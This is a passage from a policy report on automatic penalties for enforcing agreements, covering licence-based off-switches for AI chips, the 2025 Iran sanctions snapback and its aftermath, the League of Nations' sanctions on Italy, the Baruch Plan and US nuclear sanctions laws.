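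This response imposes the penalty as soon as the alarm goes off, without anyone deciding whether a violation occurred. If the fuses have blown, nobody can lift the penalty. It works better as a safeguard than as a punishment, because it destroys one chip, regardless of who opened the enclosure, and leaves the state's other chips running. A state that tries and fails to unlock a hundred chips loses only the price of those chips, which is unlikely to deter it if success would be worth far more.

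Self-disabling is still useful for enforcing promises about how chips will be used. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient if the parties only want to verify how chips have been used. But a state that promises not to use its chips in a certain way could later break the safeguards openly and do so anyway, unless breaking them also disabled the chips. Petrie and Aarne also require false alarms to be rare, and a false alarm that blew a chip's fuses could not be corrected.

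### Operating licences that run out

An operating licence can reach chips that nobody has opened, so a state could lose the use of many chips for tampering with a few. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. They would work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, every circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
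2. Each circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser, the body that issues licences.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit blocks the operation until it receives a new licence.

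Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100. Petrie and Aarne say it may be quicker to change the low-level software of existing chips so that they need occasional authorisation, though this would be less secure and would probably need the manufacturers' help.

A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal telling it to turn off. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard refusing to renew a licence as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. A chip that needs a renewed licence to keep running will stop even if its owner blocks all messages.

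An expiring licence builds a reversed default into the hardware. The chip stops unless its licence is renewed, just as a penalty under a reversed default takes effect unless a vote blocks it. The enforcing state does not have to persuade exporters or customs officers to act, and the authoriser can calculate how much more work the chips can do before they stop.

Whether the penalty is automatic depends on how the authoriser works. A large data centre would need so many licences that a computer would probably issue them. If that computer keeps issuing licences until an official tells it to stop, the chips run by default, and the official must decide whether to punish, like any government that has caught a rival cheating. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only after auditors have received evidence that the owner kept to the rules. A refused inspection would then stop the chips without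 anyone ordering a penalty, but the target state would put pressure on the auditors.

Licences may be particularly useful for missing chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that moves chips to a secret data centre and claims to have lost them. Other governments may suspect a lie but be unable to prove it. If the authoriser refuses to license any chip that inspectors cannot locate, nobody has to decide whether the state lied. A state that really has lost the chips loses nothing if they are switched off, so it has little reason to treat the refusal as an insult.

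### Licences that need several signatures

If one government signed all the licences, every other party would depend on it. Petrie and colleagues suggest dividing the power among a group of governments, so that a chip accepts a licence signed by any one of them, or requires signatures from most or all of them. If n states can sign and a licence needs k signatures, the chip stops only if at least n − k + 1 states refuse.

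If five states can sign chip licenses and each license needs one signature, all five must refuse to sign before a target state's chips stop working. A target that is one of the five can avoid the penalty by licensing its own chips, so the treaty would have to bar states from signing for themselves. If each license needs three signatures, a target that can sign for itself needs two allies to keep its chips running. If it needs five, any of the five states can switch off another state's chips by refusing to sign, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

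Requiring every signature would make the penalty easy to impose, but it would also let one state coerce the rest. Aarne and Petrie examine the same problem with software updates. In their scheme, chips lock if the governments that approve updates cannot agree on the next one before the current one expires. One government could demand concessions in return for its signature. If it had already found a way to free its own chips from the lock, it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

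The proposed remedy is to let a majority extend the life of the current update. This works less well in a small group, because two of three signatories can still combine against the third. With a lower threshold, a few governments could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of their own data centres.

Aarne and Petrie also consider using the veto deliberately, by giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI computing. A state that was falling behind would then have some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But if states used the off-switch for general bargaining, complying would no longer protect a state from having its computing disabled.

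### Altered chips and honest users

A chip that somebody has successfully altered may keep running after its licence expires. The penalty then falls only on the chips that still work as designed. This can be enough to deter a small violation. A state that has altered 2% of its chips could lose the use of the other 98%, and that loss may far outweigh what it gained. But if it has found a flaw that lets all its chips run without a licence, the licence system can't punish it at all, and the other parties need a penalty that works outside the chips, such as a trade ban or a forfeited deposit.

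The designs are also less certain to work against states than against smaller opponents. Petrie mainly considers a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars to spend, and treats a state openly trying to unlock its chips as a more ambitious test.

Switching off honest chips can also harm people who had nothing to do with the tampering, because a large country's data centres may support hospitals, banks and emergency services as well as AI research. If the enforcing state expects civilian deaths or a financial panic, it will be reluctant to let the licences lapse, and the target state will know this.

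Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that a chip allows even without a licence. These might include any work on a small cluster of chips, or running AI models that the authorities have approved as safe. Most chips that serve the public could then run permanently without a licence, and only developers would need one. A penalty would stop new AI development but leave existing services running, so it would be easier to threaten and less likely to provoke retaliation. But Petrie and colleagues consider the baseline technically very difficult. Loopholes might stay open because it would be hard to force owners to install corrections, and an approved model might later turn out to be dangerous.

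Chips whose owners follow the rules could also stop working by accident. A broken communications link would prevent licence renewal, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping copies of the keys in several places and making licences last long enough, perhaps days, for engineers to restore contact. Longer licences protect honest users better but delay the penalty. With a thirty-day licence, a state could keep using its chips for up to a month after the authoriser refused to renew.

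### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Even a state that intends to comply may see a foreign off-switch as a threat. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to meet American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

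Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile actors could exploit them.

The episode is a better guide to how a government may react to the possibility of a foreign off-switch than to the H20 itself, because the regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence. The concern was not far-fetched as a matter of policy, since O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow chips smuggled into countries under export controls to be deactivated.

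A treaty could make the mechanism less alarming by publishing the design, applying it to every party and requiring several signatures. The mechanism would still give foreign governments some control over computers that a state might need in a war. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that built the monitoring processors for another bloc's chips might exploit deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict those chips. They suggest fitting each chip with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly take control of the chip, but either might be able to stop it by making its own processor give a different output.

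Petrie and colleagues also describe a commitment that needs no foreign signature. A state locks its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period and cannot undo the lock early, and the other parties can check that the lock is in place. Each state promises to renew well before the period ends, so a missed renewal gives the others some warning. No foreign government could switch off the chips, so an enforcing state could not punish tampering that way and would have to rely on deposits, trade restrictions or some other penalty.

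## How did the Iran snapback work, and what happened when it was used?

The snapback was a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that let a single government restore UN sanctions if it believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal. No other government could veto this. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite opposition from Russia and China. The clause was a reversed default, but Iran is much weaker than the states that an agreement on AI chips would most need to restrain.

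### Getting around the veto

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran and ordered it to stop enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at about 90%, a bomb. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted strict limits, including a 3.67% cap on enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions.

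Governments that distrusted Iran took a risk by lifting the sanctions, because a single veto could stop the UN Security Council from reimposing them if Iran later cheated. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association said in a Just Security interview, *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), that the powers negotiating with Iran included the snapback because they worried about such a veto.

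Under the clause, the Council would respond to a complaint by voting on whether to continue the sanctions relief, rather than on whether to restore the sanctions. If the vote failed, the sanctions would return. To save the relief, Iran's supporters would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If France made the complaint, for example, it could then veto the resolution to continue the relief. Germany has no veto, but the relief would also end if seven members declined to vote for it.

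It is less clear who first thought of the clause. The United States submitted the text that became *Resolution 2231* (2015), in which the Council endorsed the deal and gave the snapback legal force. After the unanimous vote, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, drew attention to the snapback, according to UN Press' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Russia, which later called the use of the clause illegal, voted for the resolution, and its ambassador said at the time that the deal had reliable filters for resolving disagreements.

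The permanent members had little to fear from the clause because the sanctions it could restore applied only to Iran. They also agreed in paragraph 27 of the resolution that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state.

### The procedure

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA and paragraphs 11 to 13 of the resolution set out the steps:

1. A participant that believed Iran was breaking the deal could complain to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sat. The commission had 15 days to resolve the matter.
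2. Foreign ministers could then take up to 15 more days. At the same time, or instead, a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion.
3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider that opinion. The whole process could therefore take 35 days, or longer if the participants agreed to extend it.
4. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could notify the Security Council. This started a 30-day clock.
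5. If no Council member proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one and hold a vote within the 30 days.
6. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, six earlier resolutions would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The 30 days also served as a cure period, a fixed time in which the target state can fix the problem before the penalty takes effect. If the complaining state told the Council that the problem was resolved, the relief would continue. This gave the complaining state considerable power, because it could start the 30-day period and then decide what Iran had to do to avoid the penalty.

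Under paragraph 11, a participant only had to believe there was "significant non-performance" to trigger the snapback. The IAEA's inspectors would report what they saw, but no independent body had to find that Iran had broken the deal. The deal did not define "significant non-performance" by a quantity of uranium or any other threshold.

The snapback also had to restore all of the UN sanctions at once. For a smaller breach, a complaining state could instead suspend some of its own commitments under the deal. Iran had declared in advance that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a government that used the snapback had to expect the deal to collapse. Schelling advised dividing a large threat into small ones. A snapback designed that way might have restored the arms embargo first and the financial restrictions later.

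The resolution limited the harm to companies, because the restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts they had signed in keeping with the deal.

Finally, the snapback clause would expire with the rest of the resolution on October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Under paragraph 9, neither would expire if a state had already used the snapback to restore the sanctions.

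### Six years of breaches

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed American sanctions, a heavy penalty on Iran even though it was complying. From 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits, eventually enriching uranium to 60%. As Schelling argued, a threat works only if the target trusts that compliance will protect it. The snapback did nothing to stop one participant from imposing its own penalties.

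France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute procedure on January 14, 2020. The first stage was supposed to last 15 days, but it was extended on January 23 and then indefinitely on February 4, according to the timeline in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The Europeans in effect suspended the complaint, and it never reached the Security Council.

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, because the UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire. It argued that it was entitled to do so because paragraph 10 of the resolution names it among the "JCPOA participants". Most other Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. The Council's president refused to proceed, and the attempt failed.

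The American attempt failed without a veto because the other members did not accept that a valid notification had started the countdown. The drafters had named every participant that could use the clause, but they had not provided for one leaving.

Talks on reviving the deal began in 2021 and collapsed in 2022. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes how the dispute escalated in 2025. In June, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran was violating its inspection obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty under which most states have given up nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's parliament responded by passing a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which left inspectors without access to the sites.

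The Europeans warned Iran that they would use the snapback by the end of August unless it returned to serious negotiations. The process would then finish before Russia took over the Council's monthly presidency in October and before the snapback clause expired. Davenport told Just Security that after the expiry, the Council would be unlikely to put any new pressure on Iran unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon. Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years, so the approaching deadline may explain the timing better than any new Iranian breach.

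### August and September 2025

European and Iranian diplomats met in Geneva on August 25 but did not reach agreement. Three days later, the three European foreign ministers notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran. According to their letter, Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. This included several hundred kilograms enriched to up to 60%, which inspectors could no longer account for. The ministers also cited Iran's thousands of advanced centrifuges and its cuts to IAEA monitoring.

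The Europeans had offered to extend the snapback deadline, by six months according to an earlier letter, if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed negotiations with the United States. The last condition went beyond restoring Iran's compliance with the agreed limits, because it required diplomacy with a government that had left the deal. The Europeans were able to use the threat of the penalty as a bargaining tool because they could stop the countdown to it.

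Iran gave some ground during the 30 days. On September 9 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on arrangements for resuming inspections. They did not publish the text and described it differently. Grossi emphasised clear procedures, while Araghchi said the two sides would still have to discuss inspectors' access. The Europeans considered the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. The agreement may be a sign that the deadline put pressure on Iran, although Iran and the IAEA also had other reasons to talk.

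South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the required resolution on September 8, and the Council voted on it on September 19. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The United States was expected to veto the draft if it won nine votes, but did not need to.

The nine votes against relief would have been just enough to adopt new sanctions under the ordinary rules, if all nine members had voted for them, but Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions. Under the snapback, the same division in the Council brought sanctions back.

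On September 26, China and Russia made a last attempt with a resolution to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 until April 2026. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. According to UN Press, Pakistan's representative had argued that diplomacy needed more time and that pressure would only complicate the remaining issues.

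The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on September 28, the evening of September 27 in New York. The restored resolutions require Iran to stop all enrichment and prohibit work on ballistic missiles. They also restrict Iran's arms trade, limit finance and shipping, and freeze assets abroad. Davenport expected the restored sanctions to have little economic effect, because the American sanctions of 2018 had already ended nearly all the trade the deal made possible.

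### Was it legal?

Russia and China reject the return of the sanctions as illegal. Before the vote on September 19, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the Europeans had not followed the deal's dispute procedure. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, replied that the snapback required only notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports both positions.

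Each side could find support in the documents. In paragraph 11 of the resolution, the Council used its binding powers and required only a notification, while the resolution merely encouraged participants to use the deal's dispute procedure. But paragraph 37 of the JCPOA calls for the notification to describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure, and the Europeans had left the procedure unfinished in 2020. The British reading fits the binding text better. The drafters could have avoided the argument by putting the same conditions in both documents.

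Iran also argued that the Europeans had lost their rights as participants. In a letter of July 20, 2025, Araghchi accused them of siding with Washington and of failing to deliver the economic benefits they had promised after the American withdrawal. A similar objection defeated the United States in 2020, but unlike the United States, the Europeans had never left the deal. Iran could have brought its complaints to the Joint Commission, but the deal had no rule that a state lost the snapback by breaking its own commitments.

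The parties also disagree about whether Resolution 2231 expired on October 18. Iran's ambassador, Amir-Saeid Iravani, argued in December 2025 that it lost all legal effect that day, as Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025) reports. Russia agrees. The Europeans and their supporters answer that the sanctions had already returned by then, so the resolution could no longer end them. Paragraph 9 supports the European position if the notification was valid. If it was not, the sanctions never returned and the resolution expired as planned.

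The resolution gave no court or other independent body the power to settle these questions, so governments acted on whichever reading they preferred.

### Sanctions without monitors

The return of the old resolutions should also have revived two bodies that help enforce them. The first is a Council committee, named the 1737 Committee after the 2006 resolution that created it, which must report to the Council every 90 days. The second is a panel of independent experts who investigate violations. Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report (2025) noted that analysts predicted Russia and China might challenge both bodies.

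The panel never started work. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for it, but appointments require consensus on the Council, which it did not reach. In March 2026 the United States used its turn as Council president to try to restart the committee's reports. According to Security Council Report (2026), it took on the chair's functions and drafted a report. Russia and China said in a joint statement that month, quoted in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* (2026), that the Council could not re-establish the committee or the panel. In June the two sides were still arguing over whether the Council could put the committee's work on its agenda.

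The dispute also affected work unrelated to Iran. Members could not agree on who should lead the Iran committee, so they did not settle who would chair the Council's other subsidiary bodies in 2026. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026), and each month's president had to act as caretaker.

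The panel's mandate was due to end on September 26, 2026. On September 17 the United States proposed extending it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The three votes show how much depended on the default:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions were due to return |
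| September 26, 2025 | Extend the deal by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| September 17, 2026 | Renew the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed, so the panel's mandate ended |

The snapback's drafters made the sanctions return unless a resolution stopped them, but they left the appointment and renewal of the monitors under the ordinary rules, which required a resolution. In 2025 Russia and China failed to get a resolution to stop the sanctions. A year later the United States failed to get one to keep the panel of monitors, although it had more support than Russia and China had ever had.

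American deputy ambassador Jennifer Locetta said that without the panel, the Council would lose its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Nebenzia answered that the renewal had no legal basis because the snapback had been illegal. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports both statements and mentions that a monitoring team outside the Council could replace the panel. Several governments set up a team like this after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024.

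Britain told the General Assembly on October 1, 2026 that the sanctions remained fully in force and bound every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Massoud reported the same day that Washington was seeking a new international body to monitor them (*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). This body could investigate without the consent of Russia and China but could not oblige them to cooperate.

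A VOA editorial presenting the views of the US government has already accused Russia of buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored resolutions. These are one side's claims, and checking them would have been the panel's job. Russia does not recognise the resolutions, so it has little reason to obey them.

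### What Iran threatened and what it did

Iran had warned that it might respond to the snapback by leaving the NPT. Withdrawal would take effect three months after formal notice and remove the legal basis for most international inspections in Iran. Manouchehr Mottaki, a member of parliament, said the legislature had its "finger on the trigger" and could approve withdrawal within 24 hours. Araghchi suggested the snapback could also reverse progress with the IAEA. Davenport (2025) recorded these threats in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* while the Europeans were still negotiating.

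Iran's eventual response was milder. President Masoud Pezeshkian called the sanctions illegal but said on September 26 that Iran would not leave the treaty. Instead, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

Iran is still threatening to leave the NPT. In September 2026 PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a new withdrawal bill, and members of parliament were still debating the idea in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On November 23 Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said that lawmakers were ready to act quickly once the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).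 This implies that the leaders had not yet decided to do so.

### Did the fears come true?

One reading is that most of the feared retaliation did not happen. Iran did not leave the NPT when the sanctions returned, and its main response was to suspend an agreement less than three weeks old. On this view, the Europeans had worried too much about Iran's threats, and an enforcing state should discount similar threats in future.

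The case is only weak evidence for that conclusion. Iran had fewer ways left to retaliate because it had already stopped cooperating with inspectors after the June bombing, which had also damaged its enrichment plants. Since the restored sanctions added little to the American ones, Iran may also have seen less reason to respond than it would have in 2018. A powerful state that lost the use of its AI chips would suffer a much larger new loss and have far more ways to retaliate.

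The other reading is that the snapback closed off diplomacy. Araghchi said that Iran had offered workable proposals and made progress with France on a way to extend the clause, but that France could not win American approval. Before the snapback, Davenport had said that pressure works best with a credible diplomatic way out, and had warned that the snapback could drive Iran to retaliate and lead other states to ignore the Council. The loss of the Cairo agreement mattered because it was the only current plan for bringing inspectors back to the damaged sites. A year later, the IAEA still could not verify the amount or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

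The Europeans reply that Iran never seriously engaged with their offer. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, as the sanctions returned, that diplomacy was still an option. Without records of the private talks, it is hard to judge whether six more months would have produced an agreement. The main dispute was over enrichment, which Washington wanted Iran to give up altogether and Iran refused to abandon.

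By September 2026 the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for more than six months. The war came after the snapback, but the timing alone does not establish that the snapback caused it. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran in June 2025, before the Europeans notified the Council, so their readiness to use force did not depend on the sanctions. Davenport's worst case was that Iran would leave the NPT and move towards a weapon, which would make war highly likely, but Iran had not left the treaty when the war began. The snapback may still have made relations worse, though it is impossible to tell how much from the order of events.

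### Why removing the veto was not enough

The snapback made only the legal effect automatic, which is one of the six steps between an alarm and a penalty. That step worked well when it was used. Two permanent members opposed the sanctions but could not stop them from returning once the Council had received the notification.

The snapback clause did not make governments more willing to start the process. The Europeans knew about Iran's breaches from 2019, largely because Iran exceeded the limits openly and inspectors measured the results, so better detection would not have shortened the delay. For most of that time the Europeans had a penalty that nobody could veto, but they wanted to preserve the deal, and using the penalty would probably have ended it. A rule that started the procedure as soon as inspectors reported a defined breach would have removed that choice, but it might also have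 wrecked the talks of 2021 and 2022.

This delay weakened the snapback as a deterrent. Iran kept adding to its stockpile for years while the clause was in force, so the threat did not prevent those breaches. One reason may be that Iran doubted the Europeans would act. Another is that American sanctions had already done most of the damage that UN sanctions could do. In Iklé's terms, a response was uncertain and the additional loss was small.

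The penalty was also easier to reject because there was no independent finding behind it. The IAEA board's resolution of June 2025 concerned Iran's obligations to inspectors under the NPT, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether there had been significant non-performance of the JCPOA. Russia and China could therefore challenge the Europeans' right to complain without disputing the uranium figures.

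The restored resolutions bind every UN member, but the Security Council depends on states to apply them and has little power over a permanent member that refuses. Most states that wanted to punish Iran had already done so through their own sanctions. The UN sanctions could have added most by changing the behaviour of Russia and China, but both governments rejected them.

The restored sanctions also have no end date. Lifting them would ordinarily take a new Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto even if Iran returned to the old limits.

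## Have other automatic penalties been carried out?

The Iran snapback applied to one fairly weak state. Governments have also written automatic penalties that covered every member of a treaty, or any state that committed a certain act. They carried out few of these in full when a state broke the rules, although one group of American laws seems to have deterred some states from doing so.

### The League of Nations and Italy

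The League of Nations, founded in 1920 and later replaced by the UN, had one of the most sweeping automatic penalties in any treaty. Its members promised to try arbitration or another peaceful process before going to war. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that broke this promise was "ipso facto" (by that very fact) deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others. The others had agreed to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately, without a vote. But the drafters did not name anyone to decide whether a member had broken its promise.

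Taken literally, Article 16 could put a government in a state of war because two distant countries were fighting. In October 1921 the League's Assembly adopted resolutions that made the penalty much less automatic. Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions* preserves the text in a newspaper reprint from December 1935. An attack would now only entitle the other members to declare war, and each had a duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. The League's Council would recommend a starting date and a plan of action, because the Assembly thought it impossible to choose the measures in advance. Some states could postpone their share of the sanctions to reduce their own losses. The only step that stayed automatic was that the League's secretary-general had to notify the Council at once of any breach.

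The Assembly meant the resolutions as provisional guidance until formal amendments took effect. The amendments to Article 16 never took effect, so the treaty kept its automatic wording even though members had made the penalty discretionary.

After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, the League of Nations spent more than a year investigating. In February 1933 the Assembly condemned Japan's conduct but did not find that it had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so the automatic penalties in Article 16 never applied.

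Italy's invasion of Ethiopia on October 3, 1935 was harder to explain away. Within four days the other members of the Council had found Italy in breach, and 50 of the 54 states represented in the Assembly soon agreed. On November 18 most members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also stopped selling it some materials, including rubber and tin, but kept selling it coal, steel and the oil it had to import for its trucks, aircraft and warships.

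The official reason for leaving out oil was that the League should ban only goods its members largely controlled, and the United States, a major oil exporter, had never joined. Fear of war was another reason. Mussolini let the French premier, Pierre Laval, know that Italy would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. British naval commanders expected to do most of the fighting and doubted that France would help them promptly. Britain and France also wanted Italy on their side against Germany.

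In February 1936 a League committee estimated that an oil embargo would become effective in about three and a half months if the United States kept its exports at their normal level. Members kept postponing the decision. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on May 5, and the League ended its sanctions in July. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced Italy to withdraw within a week. A week is implausible given the committee's estimate, but an embargo that began with the other sanctions in November could have been effective by early March, two months before the capital fell.

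The finding against Italy took only days, but governments could still choose which sanctions to impose. They chose ones mild enough that Italy wouldn't go to war over them, and Italy was able to withstand them long enough to conquer Ethiopia.

### The Baruch Plan

The UN Charter of 1945 gave five great powers a veto over sanctions. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the US government, proposed an exception for nuclear weapons. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and would license and inspect the rest.

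Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech, in which Baruch asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". They would apply to five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
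- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

The last two resemble tampering with governed chips. The plan also made it easier to establish a violation, because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant. If inspectors saw anyone else running one, they would not have to work out its purpose.

Baruch argued that no state should be able to veto a violator's punishment, because there might be no time to debate it. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

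The speech left the choice of penalties to the negotiators. According to a 1946 news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a later version had the authority report serious violations to the treaty's members and to the UN. Governments would still have had to carry out the punishment, which could have meant war if the violator was a great power. Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, had helped prepare an earlier version of the plan without the penalties. He later wrote that promising swift and sure punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to put off the Soviet Union.

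In June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as an American telegram by Smith (1946) records. He rejected Baruch's plan on July 24. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet position, emphasises that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on a majority. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have depended on its rivals to judge whether it had broken the rules.

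The two governments also disagreed about who should disarm first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages as international control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before anything else. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan on December 31, 1946, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

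It is unclear how much the penalty clause contributed to this. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* presents Soviet documents in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and might have refused even a plan without penalties. Its refusal is still the closest precedent for how a great power responds when asked to accept a penalty it cannot block.

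### American sanctions on India and Pakistan

A national law needs no agreement from the states it may punish. In the late 1970s, after India's first nuclear test, the US Congress passed several laws requiring sanctions on countries that took certain steps towards a nuclear weapon. One of these is the Glenn Amendment. Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, explains that the president must make a formal determination once reliable information indicates a violation, and has no discretion simply to ignore the law. If a state without recognised nuclear weapons detonates one, the United States must:

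1. end most foreign aid
2. stop arms sales and refuse licences for private arms exports
3. end military financing
4. deny government credit and guarantees
5. oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank
6. ban American banks from lending to the country's government
7. stop exports of certain sensitive goods and technology

The sanctions largely exempt humanitarian aid and food. The president can waive them for a state that has only obtained weapon designs or components, but not for one that has tested or received a weapon. Highsmith, who worked on these cases as a State Department lawyer, reports that people called the sanctions for testing a weapon a "death sentence".

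India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and announced the tests, so there was little to investigate. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on May 13. Pakistan saw this but still tested its own weapons on May 28, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on it.

Congress then began to loosen the law. In July it exempted credit for farm exports, in time for American wheat growers to compete for a large Pakistani order. In October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so in November. Congress made the waiver power open-ended in 1999. Both countries kept their weapons, but President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions on September 22, 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help after the September 11 attacks.

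Highsmith writes that the penalty nevertheless hurt both economies, partly through lost foreign investment, and that the harm lasted well beyond the sanctions. Because the law had no waiver, even the first exemption took two months and an act of Congress. Highsmith doubts that Congress would act so readily today, even for an ally. A law without a waiver may therefore constrain a president more when the legislature is divided.

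### Clinton's objection

On April 27, 1998, two weeks before India's tests, Clinton asked a group of evangelical Christian leaders to stop supporting a bill that would impose sanctions on governments that persecuted religious believers. He told them that such laws put pressure on officials to "fudge", or overlook, violations to avoid imposing the penalty. Deseret News' *Clinton Assails Automatic Sanctions* called the remarks unusually frank. JTA's *President Clinton Urged Christian Evangelical Leaders to Withdraw* reported that he also said the bill would put American foreign policy in a straitjacket.

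Clinton had an interest in keeping discretion for the presidency, but earlier American policy towards Pakistan supports the point. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 reversed the default, so that most American aid to Pakistan would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this every year until 1989, while American officials increasingly doubted it. The United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghans fighting Soviet troops. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, Bush refused to certify and the aid stopped.

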